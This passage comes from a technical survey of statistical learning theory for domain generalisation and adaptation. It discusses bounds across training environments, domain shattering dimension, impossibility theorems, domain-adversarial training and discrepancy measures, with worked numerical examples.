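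Those two terms are large. At 95% confidence, the last term is 1.99 for 5 environments and 0.44 for 100, and it falls to 0.1 only with about 2,000. C_N is the complexity of H on N examples, as if each environment supplied only one. Linear rules on ten measurements can fit any labels on up to 11 examples in general position. With 11 hospitals or fewer, 2C_N therefore equals 1 for the 0-1 loss, and the bound is vacuous regardless of the training error.

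Because of the extra complexity term, a model class simple enough to generalise to new patients at the same hospitals may still be too complex to generalise to new hospitals. Li and colleagues therefore recommend regularising more strongly than usual and choosing the strength by the error in held-out environments. Held-out records from the training environments would underestimate the error in new environments.

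### Average, quantile and worst case

A classifier can have a low average risk across environments and still fail badly in some of them. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a classifier that makes no errors in three quarters of environments and is always wrong in the rest. Its average risk is 0.25, the same as that of a classifier that errs on a quarter of the examples in every environment.

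*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) proposes bounding a quantile of the risk instead. The q-quantile risk of h is the smallest number t such that R_T(h) ≤ t with probability at least q over the draw of T. For the classifier that fails in a quarter of environments, the 0.75-quantile is 0 and the 0.9-quantile is 1. At q = 1, the quantile is the worst-case risk, excluding environments with probability zero under Q.

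An average can be turned into a quantile. By Markov's inequality, the risk exceeds R̄(h)/κ in at most a share κ of environments, so an average risk of 2% allows at most 10% of hospitals to have an error rate above 20%. Li and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, which also takes account of the variance V of the risk across environments. With probability at least 1 − κ over the draw of T,

R_T(h) ≤ R̄(h) + √( V(1 − κ)/κ ).

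If the average risk is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.02, the risk is at most 0.19 in 95% of environments, whereas Markov's inequality gives a vacuous limit of 2. But V is a property of Q, and Li and colleagues warn that it may be large even when the variance across the training environments is small. They instead bound V using the average risk, but this doesn't improve on Markov's inequality, which already gives the best limit obtainable from the average alone.

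Counting environments directly is simpler. Suppose h has risk at most t in all N training environments. If its risk exceeded t in more than a share κ of all environments, the probability that none of the N draws included such an environment would be at most (1 − κ)^N. Setting this bound equal to δ gives κ = 1 − δ^(1/N). Claiming with 95% confidence that the risk is at most t in 95% of hospitals therefore requires 59 training hospitals. If h is the best of a thousand candidates, δ is replaced by δ/1000 and the number rises to 194.

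The table gives both kinds of guarantee at 95% confidence. The two columns on the right assume that the chosen hypothesis had risk at most t in every training environment.

| Training environments | Added to average risk, one hypothesis | Added to average risk, best of 1,000 | Share of environments with risk above t, one hypothesis | Share with risk above t, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
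| 20 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 600 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

Eastwood and colleagues prove that, given enough environments and records, the estimated quantile risk converges to the true one simultaneously for all hypotheses in a class. With too few records, the estimated risk is inaccurate, and with too few environments, it may correspond to a different quantile from the one intended.

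Eastwood and colleagues also train models to minimise an estimated quantile. On photographs of animals from 243 camera traps, with 48 other traps for testing, ordinary training gave an average test loss of 1.31 and a 0.9-quantile of 2.73. Minimising the estimated 0.9-quantile reduced these to 0.98 and 1.81. They did not expect the average to fall as well, and suggest that there may be too few test traps, or that the test traps may not come from the same distribution as the training traps.

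No number of random draws gives a worst-case guarantee without further assumptions. If one in a thousand hospitals is of a certain kind, 100 random draws will include none of that kind about 90% of the time, and the classifier may fail completely at those hospitals.

### The domain shattering dimension

Counting hypotheses gives no useful bound when the class is infinite. Dwork and colleagues instead use the *domain shattering dimension*, which measures the class's ability to divide environments into those where a hypothesis does well and those where it does badly. Fix an error threshold τ and a margin α. The class H shatters a set of environments if, for every subset, some h in H has error below τ − α in each environment of the subset and above τ in each of the others. The dimension g is the size of the largest set that H shatters.

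Take τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, so a classifier does well at a hospital if its error is below 20% and badly if its error is above 30%. Suppose H has four classifiers and there are three hospitals.

| Classifier | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B | Error at hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| h₂ | 10% | 40% | 15% |
| h₃ | 40% | 10% | 35% |
| h₄ | 40% | 40% | 35% |

H shatters hospitals A and B, because all four combinations of good and bad performance occur. It does not shatter A and C, because every classifier that does well at A also does well at C. A learner who has seen A therefore gains nothing from C. Shattering all three hospitals would take eight classifiers, more than H contains, so the dimension is 2.

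The learner in their theorem chooses the hypothesis with the smallest maximum estimated error across the training environments. Let ε be the error of these estimates. The theorem assumes that some h* in H has error at most τ − α − 2ε in every environment. This assumption serves the same purpose as the small joint error in the two-environment case.

1. The largest estimated error of h* is below τ − α − ε, and the chosen hypothesis cannot have a larger one. Its true error is therefore below τ − α in every training environment.
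2. A hypothesis that does badly in more than a share κ of environments avoids all of them in N draws with probability at most (1 − κ)^N, as before.
3. A class of dimension g can sort N environments into good and bad in only about N^(O(g log N)) ways, if one ignores the cases between τ − α and τ. This number takes the place of K.

Solving for κ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen hypothesis has error above τ in at most a share

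O( (g log² N + log(1/δ)) / N )

of environments. The proof leaves the constant unspecified, so the theorem shows how the share falls with N but doesn't give a number of hospitals.

Taking the largest error across environments matters here because pooling all the records can fail. Dwork and colleagues compare a hypothesis with 30% error in every environment to one with no error in half the environments and 50% in the other half. Pooled training selects the second because its average error is only 25%, but its error exceeds a 30% target in half the environments.

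If H has VC dimension d, then g is at most of order d log(1/α), and for some classes it is that large. So any class that is learnable from one environment is also learnable across environments in this sense, provided h* exists. Often g is much smaller than d. Suppose that the labelled discrepancy between any two environments is at most α. (Dwork and colleagues call this quantity the H-divergence, but Ben-David and colleagues gave that name to a different quantity.) Then a hypothesis with error below τ − α in one environment has error below τ in all of them, so H cannot shatter any pair, and g is at most 1. More generally, if every environment is within α/2 of one of k reference environments, g is at most k. Bounding the discrepancy is one way to show that g is small, but the learner does not need to compute the discrepancy.

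Dwork and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for an enlarged family of environments. They enlarge it because a learner who knows the original family in advance may be able to find h* without any data, however large g is. Each shattered environment gets a twin, made largely by reversing its labels, such that no hypothesis does well in both. The learner has to see an environment to tell which twin it is, and the share of failures is then at least of order (g + log(1/δ))/N. This holds for a stricter error threshold than the upper bound. With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the upper bound guarantees errors of at most 30%, while the lower bound applies to learners with a target error below 22.2%. The paper's subtitle calls the characterisation tight, which is true up to logarithms, this difference in thresholds and the added environments.

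### A lower bound without a universally good hypothesis

*Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) proves a lower bound for the average risk. All environments in its construction share the same p inputs, but each draws its own labels for them. For each input, one label is more common across environments by a margin of at least μ, and the best classifier predicts that label.

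However many records the learner has from an environment, they supply one vote on each input. The expected excess risk over the best classifier is therefore at least a constant times

min{ (p − 1)/(Nμ), √( (p − 1)/N ) }

for the worst distribution over environments. When the margin is small the square root applies, and halving the excess takes four times as many environments. Li and colleagues' upper bound shrinks at the same rate.

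The share of failures in the theorem of Dwork and colleagues falls faster, roughly as 1/N. The two results don't conflict, because with a small margin the labels are nearly fair coin tosses. Every classifier then has error near ½ in a typical environment, so the h* that their theorem assumes does not exist.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on versions of Colored MNIST with different numbers of environments. They drew e, the probability that a digit has the wrong colour for its label, at random between 0 and 1. They tested at e = 0.5, where colour is useless and the best possible accuracy is 75%. Ordinary training reached 67.0% with 4 environments, 73.1% with 20 and 74.4% with 192. This is a favourable case because the test environment lies in the middle of the training range.

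They also claim that their theorem predicts the failure of future algorithms on the original Colored MNIST, which has two training environments. That goes too far, because the theorem concerns the worst distribution over environments, not the one in Colored MNIST. Eastwood and colleagues had reached 71.4% accuracy in the original test environment from the same two training environments, against 72.1% for a network trained on digits without colour. They started from an ordinarily trained network and then minimised a high quantile of the risk, which favours classifiers with equal risk in both environments. Two environments were enough because the classifiers with equal risk in this dataset happen to be those that use shape.

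### Environments chosen by an adversary

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) drop the distribution Q and let an adversary choose both the training environments and the target. An absolute guarantee is then impossible, because the adversary could make all the training hospitals identical and the target very different.

The guarantee is relative. Each training environment eliminates the hypotheses whose error there exceeds a limit β. The learner's error on the target must then be no higher than that of the worst surviving hypothesis, plus a small allowance. Suppose H contains only the colour and shape classifiers for Colored MNIST, and β is 0.25. Neither has a training error above 0.25, so both survive, and the guarantee permits an error of 0.9, the colour classifier's error in the test environment. A third training environment with e = 0.5 would eliminate the colour classifier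 and lower the permitted error to 0.25. Adding a thousand environments with e between 0.1 and 0.2 instead would eliminate neither classifier, so the number of environments alone does not determine the guarantee.

The lower bounds in *Rural Readiness* concern labelled records, not environments. Suppose some hypothesis has error at most β₀ < β in every training environment. In the worst case over classes of VC dimension d, the learner needs about

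β/(β − β₀)² · N( d + log(1/δ) )

records in total, up to logarithmic factors. Merely finding a predictor that does well in all N training environments takes far fewer, with N and d added instead of multiplied. But such a predictor may be a vote among several hypotheses, which need not belong to H, and may do worse on the target than every survivor.

The factor N drops to 1/κ if a hypothesis is kept even when it exceeds β in up to a fraction κ of the training environments. With 1,000 hospitals and κ = 0.01, the factor drops from 1,000 to 100, and the learner need not collect records from every hospital. The guarantee is weaker, however, because more hypotheses are kept and the worst of them may be worse.

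Under random sampling, the same method reduces the number of labelled records that the approach of Dwork, Hu and Shao requires, but not the number of environments, which must still grow with the domain shattering dimension. A few labelled target records don't help much either. In the worst case, the learner needs as many source records as before until it has enough target records to learn from those alone.

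### Bounds that keep a discrepancy and bounds that do not

Preprints from autumn 2026 differ in how much their bounds depend on the target environment. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) bounds the target risk by the sum of the training error, a term for sampling error and a term for the distance between sources and target. For a loss between 0 and 1, the distance term is 2√2 times the average Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure based on the ratio of densities that ranges from 0 to 0.83. When the average exceeds 0.36, the bound is greater than 1 and therefore vacuous. Zheng acknowledges that a learner without target data has no control over this term.

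The sampling term is also wrong as stated. It multiplies √(ln(1/δ)/(2Nm)) by the largest change in average loss that replacing one environment can cause. Consider a fixed classifier and 100 environments with one record each, where each loss is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Replacing one environment changes the average by at most 0.01, so at 95% confidence the true risk should exceed the measured risk by no more than 0.0012. But the true risk is 0.5, and the measured risk is 0.49 or lower 46% of the time.

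*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) guarantees good performance on unseen targets as the number of environments and the number of records in each grow without limit. The guarantee also depends on another quantity, λ*, so more source data alone is not enough.

*Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (ICML 2026) derives a lower bound on the error in unseen environments. It finds that, under some conditions, minimising the average training error over the source environments comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate. The learner does not need to know or estimate any discrepancy between the sources and the target. The paper offers this as an explanation of why elaborate methods have failed to beat ordinary training on the DomainBed benchmark.

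Guarantees require some conditions. On Colored MNIST, for example, a learner that minimises the average training error classifies by colour and is wrong on 90% of test images. A nearly optimal rate means that no other learner could guarantee much better from the same data, but even the best possible guarantee may be poor if the target is far from every source.

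## Small discrepancy with large error

Two environments can have a small discrepancy distance and still need different classifiers. In the bound with the joint error, this distance compares only inputs, so λ has to cover any conflict between the labels. Suppose the distance is 0 and h makes no errors on the source. The bound then limits the target error of h, R_T(h), to at most λ. Since λ is the smallest sum of source and target risk in H, it cannot exceed the sum for h, which is R_T(h). The target error therefore equals λ, so if λ is 0.9, h is wrong on 90% of target examples.

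Even under covariate shift, the target error can be large when the discrepancy is small. Consider again the twenty cells and the threshold classifiers, with the source on the even cells and the target on the odd ones. In both environments, the label is now 0 on every even cell and 1 on every odd cell. The discrepancy distance is still 0.1, but the classifier that always outputs 0 makes no errors on the source and is wrong on every target input. For every threshold, the two error rates add up to at least 1, so λ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. With two thousand cells, the discrepancy distance falls to 0.001 and λ stays at 1. Redko and colleagues describe an example of this kind.

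Now let the label be 0 everywhere. The source records and the unlabelled target inputs are the same as before, but λ is 0. Any method that estimates λ from these data must return the same number in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. Unlike in the example of the reversed diagnoses, the labelling rule here is the same in both environments, so knowing that covariate shift holds does not help the learner estimate λ.

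### Three assumptions and an adversary

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) turned such examples into theorems about every learning algorithm. The learner receives any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. It can also use two of three common assumptions: covariate shift, a small discrepancy distance and a small λ. An adversary who knows the algorithm then chooses environments that satisfy those two assumptions.

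Suppose the learner is guaranteed covariate shift and a small discrepancy distance. The adversary divides the interval into many cells, labels every source input 0, and considers two rules for the target cells, all 0 or all 1. The learner's data are the same under both rules, so whatever classifier it outputs, its target errors under the two rules add up to 1, and at least one of them is ½ or more. Since this is true for every draw of the samples, the target error under one of the rules is at least ½ with probability at least ½, and the adversary picks that rule. The argument does not depend on how the learner computes its classifier. The published theorem extends the result to every class of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs.

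If the learner is guaranteed covariate shift and a small λ, the adversary puts the source on the left half of the interval, labeled all 0, and the target on the right half, again labeled all 0 or all 1. The discrepancy distance is 1. Under either labeling, some threshold classifier fits both environments, so λ is 0, but the learner cannot tell which threshold it is.

Under the remaining pair of assumptions, a small discrepancy distance and a small λ, the bound implies that ordinary training on the source is enough. Redko and colleagues conclude that covariate shift cannot replace either of these assumptions and is unnecessary when both hold. However, the learner cannot check whether λ is small.

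In both constructions the environments have no inputs in common. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that overlap may not help much. They let H contain only "always 0" and "always 1" and assume that one of the two is perfect on the target, so a single labelled target record would show which one. They also assume covariate shift and that every input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target. The discrepancy distance is 0 because the two classifiers disagree on every input in both environments.

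In a hard case under these assumptions, the source is uniform over all possible inputs and the target is uniform over half of them. The rule gives one label to that half and the other label to the rest. The learner can tell which label belongs to the target only if some target record has the same input as a source record. As in the birthday problem, the number of records needed grows like the square root of the number of possible inputs. For patient records with thirty yes-or-no findings, by the theorem, no learner can guarantee a target error of 10% with 90% confidence from fewer than about 25,000 records in total. With forty findings, the figure is about 800,000. Most of these records can be unlabelled target records, which are usually easy to get.

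In principle, smoothness can replace a small λ. Redko and colleagues report a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patient the label of the most similar source patient. The guarantee requires covariate shift, the same kind of overlap and a minimum distance between inputs with different labels. But the number of source records needed grows exponentially with the number of measurements. For ten measurements scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a minimum distance of 1, and the same error and confidence as before, about 10^37 records are needed.

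### Reweighting the source

A natural response to covariate shift is to give more weight to source records that resemble target inputs, which lowers the discrepancy distance. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues warn against trusting this reweighting. They give two tasks that need opposite treatment even though the learner receives the same data in both.

In both tasks, the source is uniform from 0 to 1 and the target is uniform from 0.9 to 1. Classifiers output 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. The source label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, with 10% error. A learner that reweights keeps only the source records above 0.9, which all have label 1, so it outputs 1 everywhere.

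In the first task, covariate shift holds, so the target label is 1, and reweighting lowers the target error from 100% to 0%. In the second task, the target label is 0, and reweighting raises the target error from 0% to 100%. (Redko and colleagues print the second target label as 1, but the error rates they give require it to be 0.) The joint error λ is 0.2 in the first task and 0.1 in the second, so reweighting fails in the task with the smaller joint error.

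### Domain-adversarial training

Neural networks offer another way to lower the discrepancy. A network computes features g(x) from an input and then applies a classifier c to them. The features are its *representation*. The bound holds for features as well as for inputs:

R_T(c∘g) ≤ R_S(c∘g) + disc(S_g, T_g) + λ_g

Here S_g and T_g are the distributions of the features in the two environments, and λ_g is the smallest sum of source and target risk that a single classifier on the features can achieve. A learner that can choose g can try to make the first two terms small at the same time.

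Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, do this with three networks. The feature extractor computes g(x). The label predictor learns the diagnoses of the source patients from their features, and the domain classifier learns to tell from the features which hospital a patient comes from. Training uses the quantity

(label loss on the source) − μ · (loss of the domain classifier on source and target),

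where μ sets the balance. The feature extractor and the label predictor minimise it, while the domain classifier maximises it by reducing its own loss. If training succeeds, the features predict the diagnosis but no longer give away the hospital.

Ordinary training computes a gradient, which determines how to change each weight in a network to lower the loss. Ganin and colleagues insert a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. This layer passes the features to the classifier unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back to the extractor. The same step that improves the domain classifier therefore also changes the features to make the domains harder to tell apart.

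Ganin and colleagues reported better accuracy than earlier methods on Amazon reviews and on the Office image collection. They derive their objective from a version of the bound that uses the H-divergence, although the general bound needs the HΔH-divergence. A more serious problem is that their objective omits the joint error, λ_g. When the inputs and the hypothesis class are fixed, the joint error is a property of the task. But when the network learns its own features, λ_g changes during training, and nothing in the objective keeps it small.

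A representation that maps every patient to the same point makes the discrepancy 0 but removes all information about the diagnosis. Training would usually avoid such a representation because its source error would be high. The harder case is a representation that brings both the discrepancy and the source error to 0 but still has a large error in the unseen environment.

### A perfect alignment that fails

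Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct an example. The source inputs are uniform on [−1, 0] and have label 1 when x is above −0.5. The target inputs are uniform on [1, 2] and have label 1 when x is below 1.5. A classifier that outputs 1 exactly when x is between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either environment.

Their representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both environments are then uniform on [0, 1], so the discrepancy is 0 for any class. But the source label is now 1 above 0.5 and the target label is 1 below it. A source patient at −0.2, with label 1, and a target patient at 1.8, with label 0, both end up at 0.8. Whatever a classifier outputs there is wrong for one of them. The same is true at every other point, so

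R_S(c∘g) + R_T(c∘g) = 1

for every classifier c. If c outputs 1 above 0.6, its source error is 0.1 and its target error 0.9. Moving the threshold to 0.5 removes the source error and makes the target error 1.

The labels would agree everywhere if g reflected target inputs instead of shifting them, mapping x to 2 − x, and still added 1 to source inputs. Both environments would again be uniform on [0, 1].

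| Representation | Discrepancy distance | Joint error | Target error of a classifier with no source error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs, interval classifiers | 1 | 0 | between 0 and 0.5 |
| Target shifted onto [0, 1] | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Target reflected onto [0, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shift leaves the bound at 1 but moves all of it from the discrepancy, which the learner can estimate, to the joint error, which it cannot. The shift also does harm, because without it an interval classifier trained on the source inputs would be wrong on at most half the target. Yet the shift and the reflection give the same source error and discrepancy, so domain-adversarial training does not favor either. In practice, which one it learns would depend on the network's architecture and starting weights.

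Zhao and colleagues propose an upper bound that replaces λ by the average difference between the two labelling functions, as in the total variation bound. After the shift this difference is 1, so their bound is large, as it should be. They also infer that under covariate shift, where the difference is 0, a low source error and a small discrepancy are enough for a low target error. This contradicts the impossibility theorem, and the twenty cells with alternating labels are a counterexample. The classifier "always 0" has no source error, the discrepancy is 0.1 and the labelling function is the same in both environments, so their bound is 0.1, but the target error is 1. Their theorem allows any class H, but a proof that uses the supremum requires the labelling functions to belong to H, as in the argument for the discrepancy distance without λ.

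### The cost of differing label frequencies

In the example above, half the inputs have label 1 in each environment. If this share differs between environments, exactly aligning the feature distributions makes errors unavoidable. Suppose 20% of the first hospital's patients have pneumonia and 60% of the second's. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier on them diagnoses pneumonia in the same share q of patients at both. Its error rate is at least |q − 0.2| at the first hospital and at least |q − 0.6| at the second, because any difference between the share diagnosed with pneumonia and the share who have it must come from misdiagnosed patients. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 0.4 for every q.

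Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that also covers imperfect alignment. They measure differences by the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, here with logarithms to base 2, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Let S_Y and T_Y be the distributions of the labels. If the labels differ at least as much as the features, then

R_S(c∘g) + R_T(c∘g) ≥ ½ ( d_JS(S_Y, T_Y) − d_JS(S_g, T_g) )².

The proof has three steps.

1. The predictions depend only on the features, so their distributions in the two environments are no further apart than those of the features.
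2. In each environment, the distance between the true labels and the predictions is at most the square root of the error rate.
3. By the triangle inequality, the distance between S_Y and T_Y is at most the feature distance plus the two square roots. Rearranging and squaring gives the bound.

The distance between the two hospitals' labels is about 0.35, so with perfect alignment the published bound is about 0.06, far below the 0.4 from counting diagnoses. When alignment is perfect, the counting argument always gives a bound at least twice as large. The published bound is still useful when alignment is only partial, and a corollary shows that it also holds when each environment has its own feature extractor.

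The bound is 0 in the shifted example, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, because the label frequencies match there. Equal frequencies therefore do not guarantee success. The theorem also does not support their remark that, when frequencies differ, minimising the source error and the discrepancy will only increase the target error. For example, an untrained classifier might be wrong half the time at both hospitals, and training could reduce its error to 0 at the first and to 0.4 at the second. The theorem gives a lower bound on the sum of the two errors, so reducing one forces the other to rise only once the sum has reached that bound.

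Their experiments do show target accuracy falling during training. They applied domain-adversarial training to three collections of digit images, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, in which the ten digits occur with different frequencies. On all four source and target pairs they plot, target accuracy rose quickly within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. Someone training without target labels would not have known when to stop. The decline fits their explanation, and they report the same pattern on collections they had deliberately unbalanced. But a network that matched one digit's features to another's, as in the shifted example, could show the same decline even if the digit frequencies were equal.

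*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) gives a hypothetical medical example that combines both problems. Pneumonia is the more common condition at one hospital and cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, at another. An alignment method that ignores diagnoses may match the largest patient groups at the two hospitals with each other, and so treat the two diseases as one. The counting argument gives a lower bound on the error in such a case. If every patient has exactly one of the two conditions, and pneumonia accounts for 80% of patients at the first hospital and 20% at the second, a classifier on perfectly aligned features that is always right at the first hospital is wrong for at least 60% of patients at the second.

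### Information lost in the representation

In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath attribute the problem to information lost from the features. A representation is *invertible* if the input can be recovered from the features. The shift in the example above is not invertible, because it maps both −0.2 and 1.8 to 0.8. Before the shift, a single rule labelled both environments correctly. Afterwards, the label depends on both the features and the environment, so the assumption of covariate shift no longer holds.

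They object that the label must remain predictable from the features in the target, but the learner can check this only in the source. Training may remove information that is needed only in the target. Suppose fever reveals pneumonia in the first hospital's patients, but only a certain blood value reveals it in the second hospital's older patients. Suppose also that this blood value is distributed differently at the two hospitals. The domain classifier can use it to tell the hospitals apart, and the label predictor does not need it, so training tends to remove it from the features. The source error stays at 0, but no classifier using the remaining features can diagnose the older patients. Johansson and colleagues call the resulting increase in target error unobservable.

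Requiring the representation to be invertible would prevent this loss but would also rule out perfect alignment in most cases. An invertible representation preserves the total variation between the environments, because every event defined on the inputs corresponds to an event defined on the features. It can still lower the discrepancy for a limited class of classifiers by rearranging the inputs so that those classifiers can no longer distinguish the environments. Johansson and colleagues offer a bound that instead measures how far the two environments fail to overlap, and that is exact when the environments are identical.

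Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, summarise the objection too strongly when they say that a non-invertible representation always increases the joint error. Dropping a measurement with no bearing on the diagnosis leaves the joint error unchanged, and useful representations discard much irrelevant information, such as the lighting in a photograph. Sicilia and colleagues reply to the objection that nobody knows how much the joint error grows in practice, and they assume that it stays small.

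### When alignment helps

Alignment certainly works in some cases. Suppose pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals, and the features have the same distribution at both among patients with pneumonia and among patients without it. Then features and diagnoses have the same joint distribution at both hospitals, so every classifier on the features has the same error rate at both. If the features also retain enough information for a low source error, the target error is equally low.

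A domain classifier that sees only the features tests whether the patients as a whole look alike across environments, so it does not enforce the second condition. In the shifted example the patients do look alike as a whole, although those with the same label lie on opposite sides of 0.5. Defenders of domain-adversarial training argue that such reversals are rare in real data, and that a network that applies the same weights to both environments will usually place similar patients together. This is plausible for photographs of the same objects under different lighting, but it is an assumption about λ_g.

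Unequal frequencies are easier to deal with. Sicilia and colleagues recommend a variant of domain-adversarial training that weights each source example. If 20% of patients have pneumonia at the first hospital and 60% at the second, each source patient with pneumonia gets a weight of 3 and each of the others 0.5, which makes the weighted frequencies equal. The learner has no diagnoses from the second hospital, but it can estimate the 60% if patients with the same diagnosis have the same distribution of features at both hospitals. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of the others at the first hospital, and 58% of all patients at the second. Then the share p of patients with pneumonia at the second hospital satisfies 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.58, so p is 0.6. If the assumption about the features is false, the estimate and the weights are wrong.

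The early rise in accuracy on the digit images is some evidence that alignment can help even when frequencies differ moderately. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning* gives more recent evidence from VLCS and PACS, two image benchmarks with mild class imbalance. The networks had no target data, so they could align only the training environments with one another.

| Training method | VLCS, average accuracy | VLCS, rarest classes | PACS, average accuracy | PACS, rarest classes |
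|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.4% | 58.6% | 82.2% | 71.5% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 76.7% | 62.8% | 82.8% | 76.1% |
| The paper's own method | 78.0% | 61.9% | 85.7% | 79.4% |

Domain-adversarial training gained most on the rarest classes, where the hypothetical example suggests it would do the most harm. The average gain on PACS is too small to be strong evidence, since results varied by 0.3 to 0.5 points between repetitions. The paper's own method deliberately matches the average prediction for each class across environments, rather than the overall distribution of inputs. This is closer to the condition under which alignment is certain to work, and the method has the highest average on both benchmarks. However, it also changes the loss in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of matching class by class. Isolating that effect would require training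 on the same images with both kinds of alignment and varying only the label frequencies.

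## Large discrepancy with small error

The discrepancy can be large even when the trained model does well in the target. It is a supremum over pairs of hypotheses, so a single pair can set its value, even one that no reasonable training procedure would return. On the twenty cells, a richer class raised the discrepancy distance from 0.1 to 1 with the same data. Neural networks are also very rich classes. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) suspect that the discrepancy is almost never small for the shifts people care about, though they do not measure it.

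### One changed pixel

Their example is a network trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs. The top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph and yellow in every test photograph. Nobody would expect this difference to affect the network's accuracy.

But the network could represent either of two rules about equally easily. The plain rule recognises the animal and ignores the pixel. The pixel rule gives the same answer as the plain rule when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. The two rules agree on every training photograph and disagree on every test photograph, so the discrepancy distance is 1. The joint error λ is 0 because the plain rule is correct in both environments. The bound is therefore R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + 1, which is vacuous even for the plain rule.

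The pixel rule is wrong on every test photograph, so no bound that covers every hypothesis in the class equally can be tighter. The same thing happened to the shape classifier on Colored MNIST. The training photographs do not distinguish between the two rules either. If networks usually learn the plain rule, it must be because of the training procedure, which does not appear in the bound.

### Learning the minimum of a list

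*Positional Attention* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the training data do exclude the troublesome hypothesis, but the bound is still poor. The task is to find the smallest number in a list, and the loss is the absolute error. Each number is drawn uniformly from the integers 0 to 3 in the source and 0 to 4 in the target.

The class consists of transformers, networks that pass information between the positions of a sequence, in a variant where the routes depend only on position. Such a network can find the minimum as in a knockout tournament, comparing the numbers in pairs and then comparing the winners. Each comparison computes

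min(a, b) = ½( a + b − |a − b| ).

Changing the last minus to a plus gives the maximum, so the class also contains the function that returns the largest number.

The two functions differ by the range of the list. In long lists the range is almost always 3 in the source and 4 in the target, so the discrepancy distance is at least about 1. For lists of eight numbers, the average ranges are 2.79 and 3.63, so the discrepancy distance is at least 0.84. Since the minimum belongs to the class, λ is 0. Under the bound, a network with no source error could therefore be off by 0.84 on average in the target. This guarantee is very weak, because always answering 0 would be off by only 0.19 on average there.

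Back de Luca and colleagues also trained networks on lists of real numbers between −2 and 2 and tested them on wider ranges. Their variant was much more stable than a standard transformer on several of these tasks, including computing running minimums. The lower limit calculated above is the same for any class that contains both functions, so it doesn't explain this difference.

Source labels rule out the maximum function, which is off by 2.79 on average in the source, but not the pixel rule. A repair that uses source labels can therefore help with the list, but the photographs require something more.

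### Fixing one of the two hypotheses

*On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2020) compares several repairs on a simple pair of environments. The wide environment is uniform from 0 to 1. The narrow one is uniform on a short interval around 0.5, here 0.45 to 0.55, like a hospital that sees only borderline cases. The class contains the threshold classifiers and their opposites, and the correct threshold is 0.5. Thresholds 0.45 and 0.55 disagree on every input in the narrow environment and on a tenth of those in the wide one, so the discrepancy distance is 0.9 in both directions.

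The simplest repair keeps one member of the pair fixed. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on Source-guided Discrepancy* fixes it at h_S, the best hypothesis in the source:

sdisc(S, T) = sup over h in H of | E_S ℓ(h, h_S) − E_T ℓ(h, h_S) |

This *source-guided discrepancy* is never larger than the discrepancy distance, and it can replace the latter in the bound of Mansour and colleagues:

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h_T) + E_S ℓ(h, h_S) + sdisc(S, T) + E_T ℓ(h_S, h_T)

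The published proof works unchanged, because it uses the discrepancy only for pairs that contain h_S. The first and last terms still require target labels.

The source-guided discrepancy is also easier to compute. For 0-1 loss, it can be computed with the label-flipping method for the labelled discrepancy, using h_S to label the data in both environments. Doubling the data makes this computation about 8 times slower with a convex loss and a standard solver, whereas it can make the paper's method for approximating the discrepancy distance 256 times slower.

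In a toy experiment, the paper used two sources and a target, each with one round cloud of points per class. The first source was the target moved down by two units, and the second had its clouds in quite different places. A classifier trained on the first source had a target error of 0, and one trained on the second had a target error of 0.49. Half the H-divergence was 0.69 for the first source and 0.49 for the second, which wrongly favours the second. The paper's new measure, the source-guided discrepancy, ranked the sources correctly, with 0.27 for the first and 0.49 for the second, but 0.27 is still far above an error of 0.

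Source-guided discrepancy also did better than the H-divergence on digit images. The task was to rank ten sources, five of them corrupted by noise, by their usefulness for a target of ordinary handwritten digits. The H-divergence was at its maximum for every source, so it could not rank them. The ranking by source-guided discrepancy improved as the sample size grew.

In the narrow and wide environments, fixing h_S at 0.5 halves the discrepancy from 0.9 to 0.45. Fixing h_S does not reduce the discrepancy in the other two examples. The minimum function is the best hypothesis in the source, but the supremum still includes its comparison with the maximum function. The plain rule is also still compared with the pixel rule, so the discrepancy there stays at 1.

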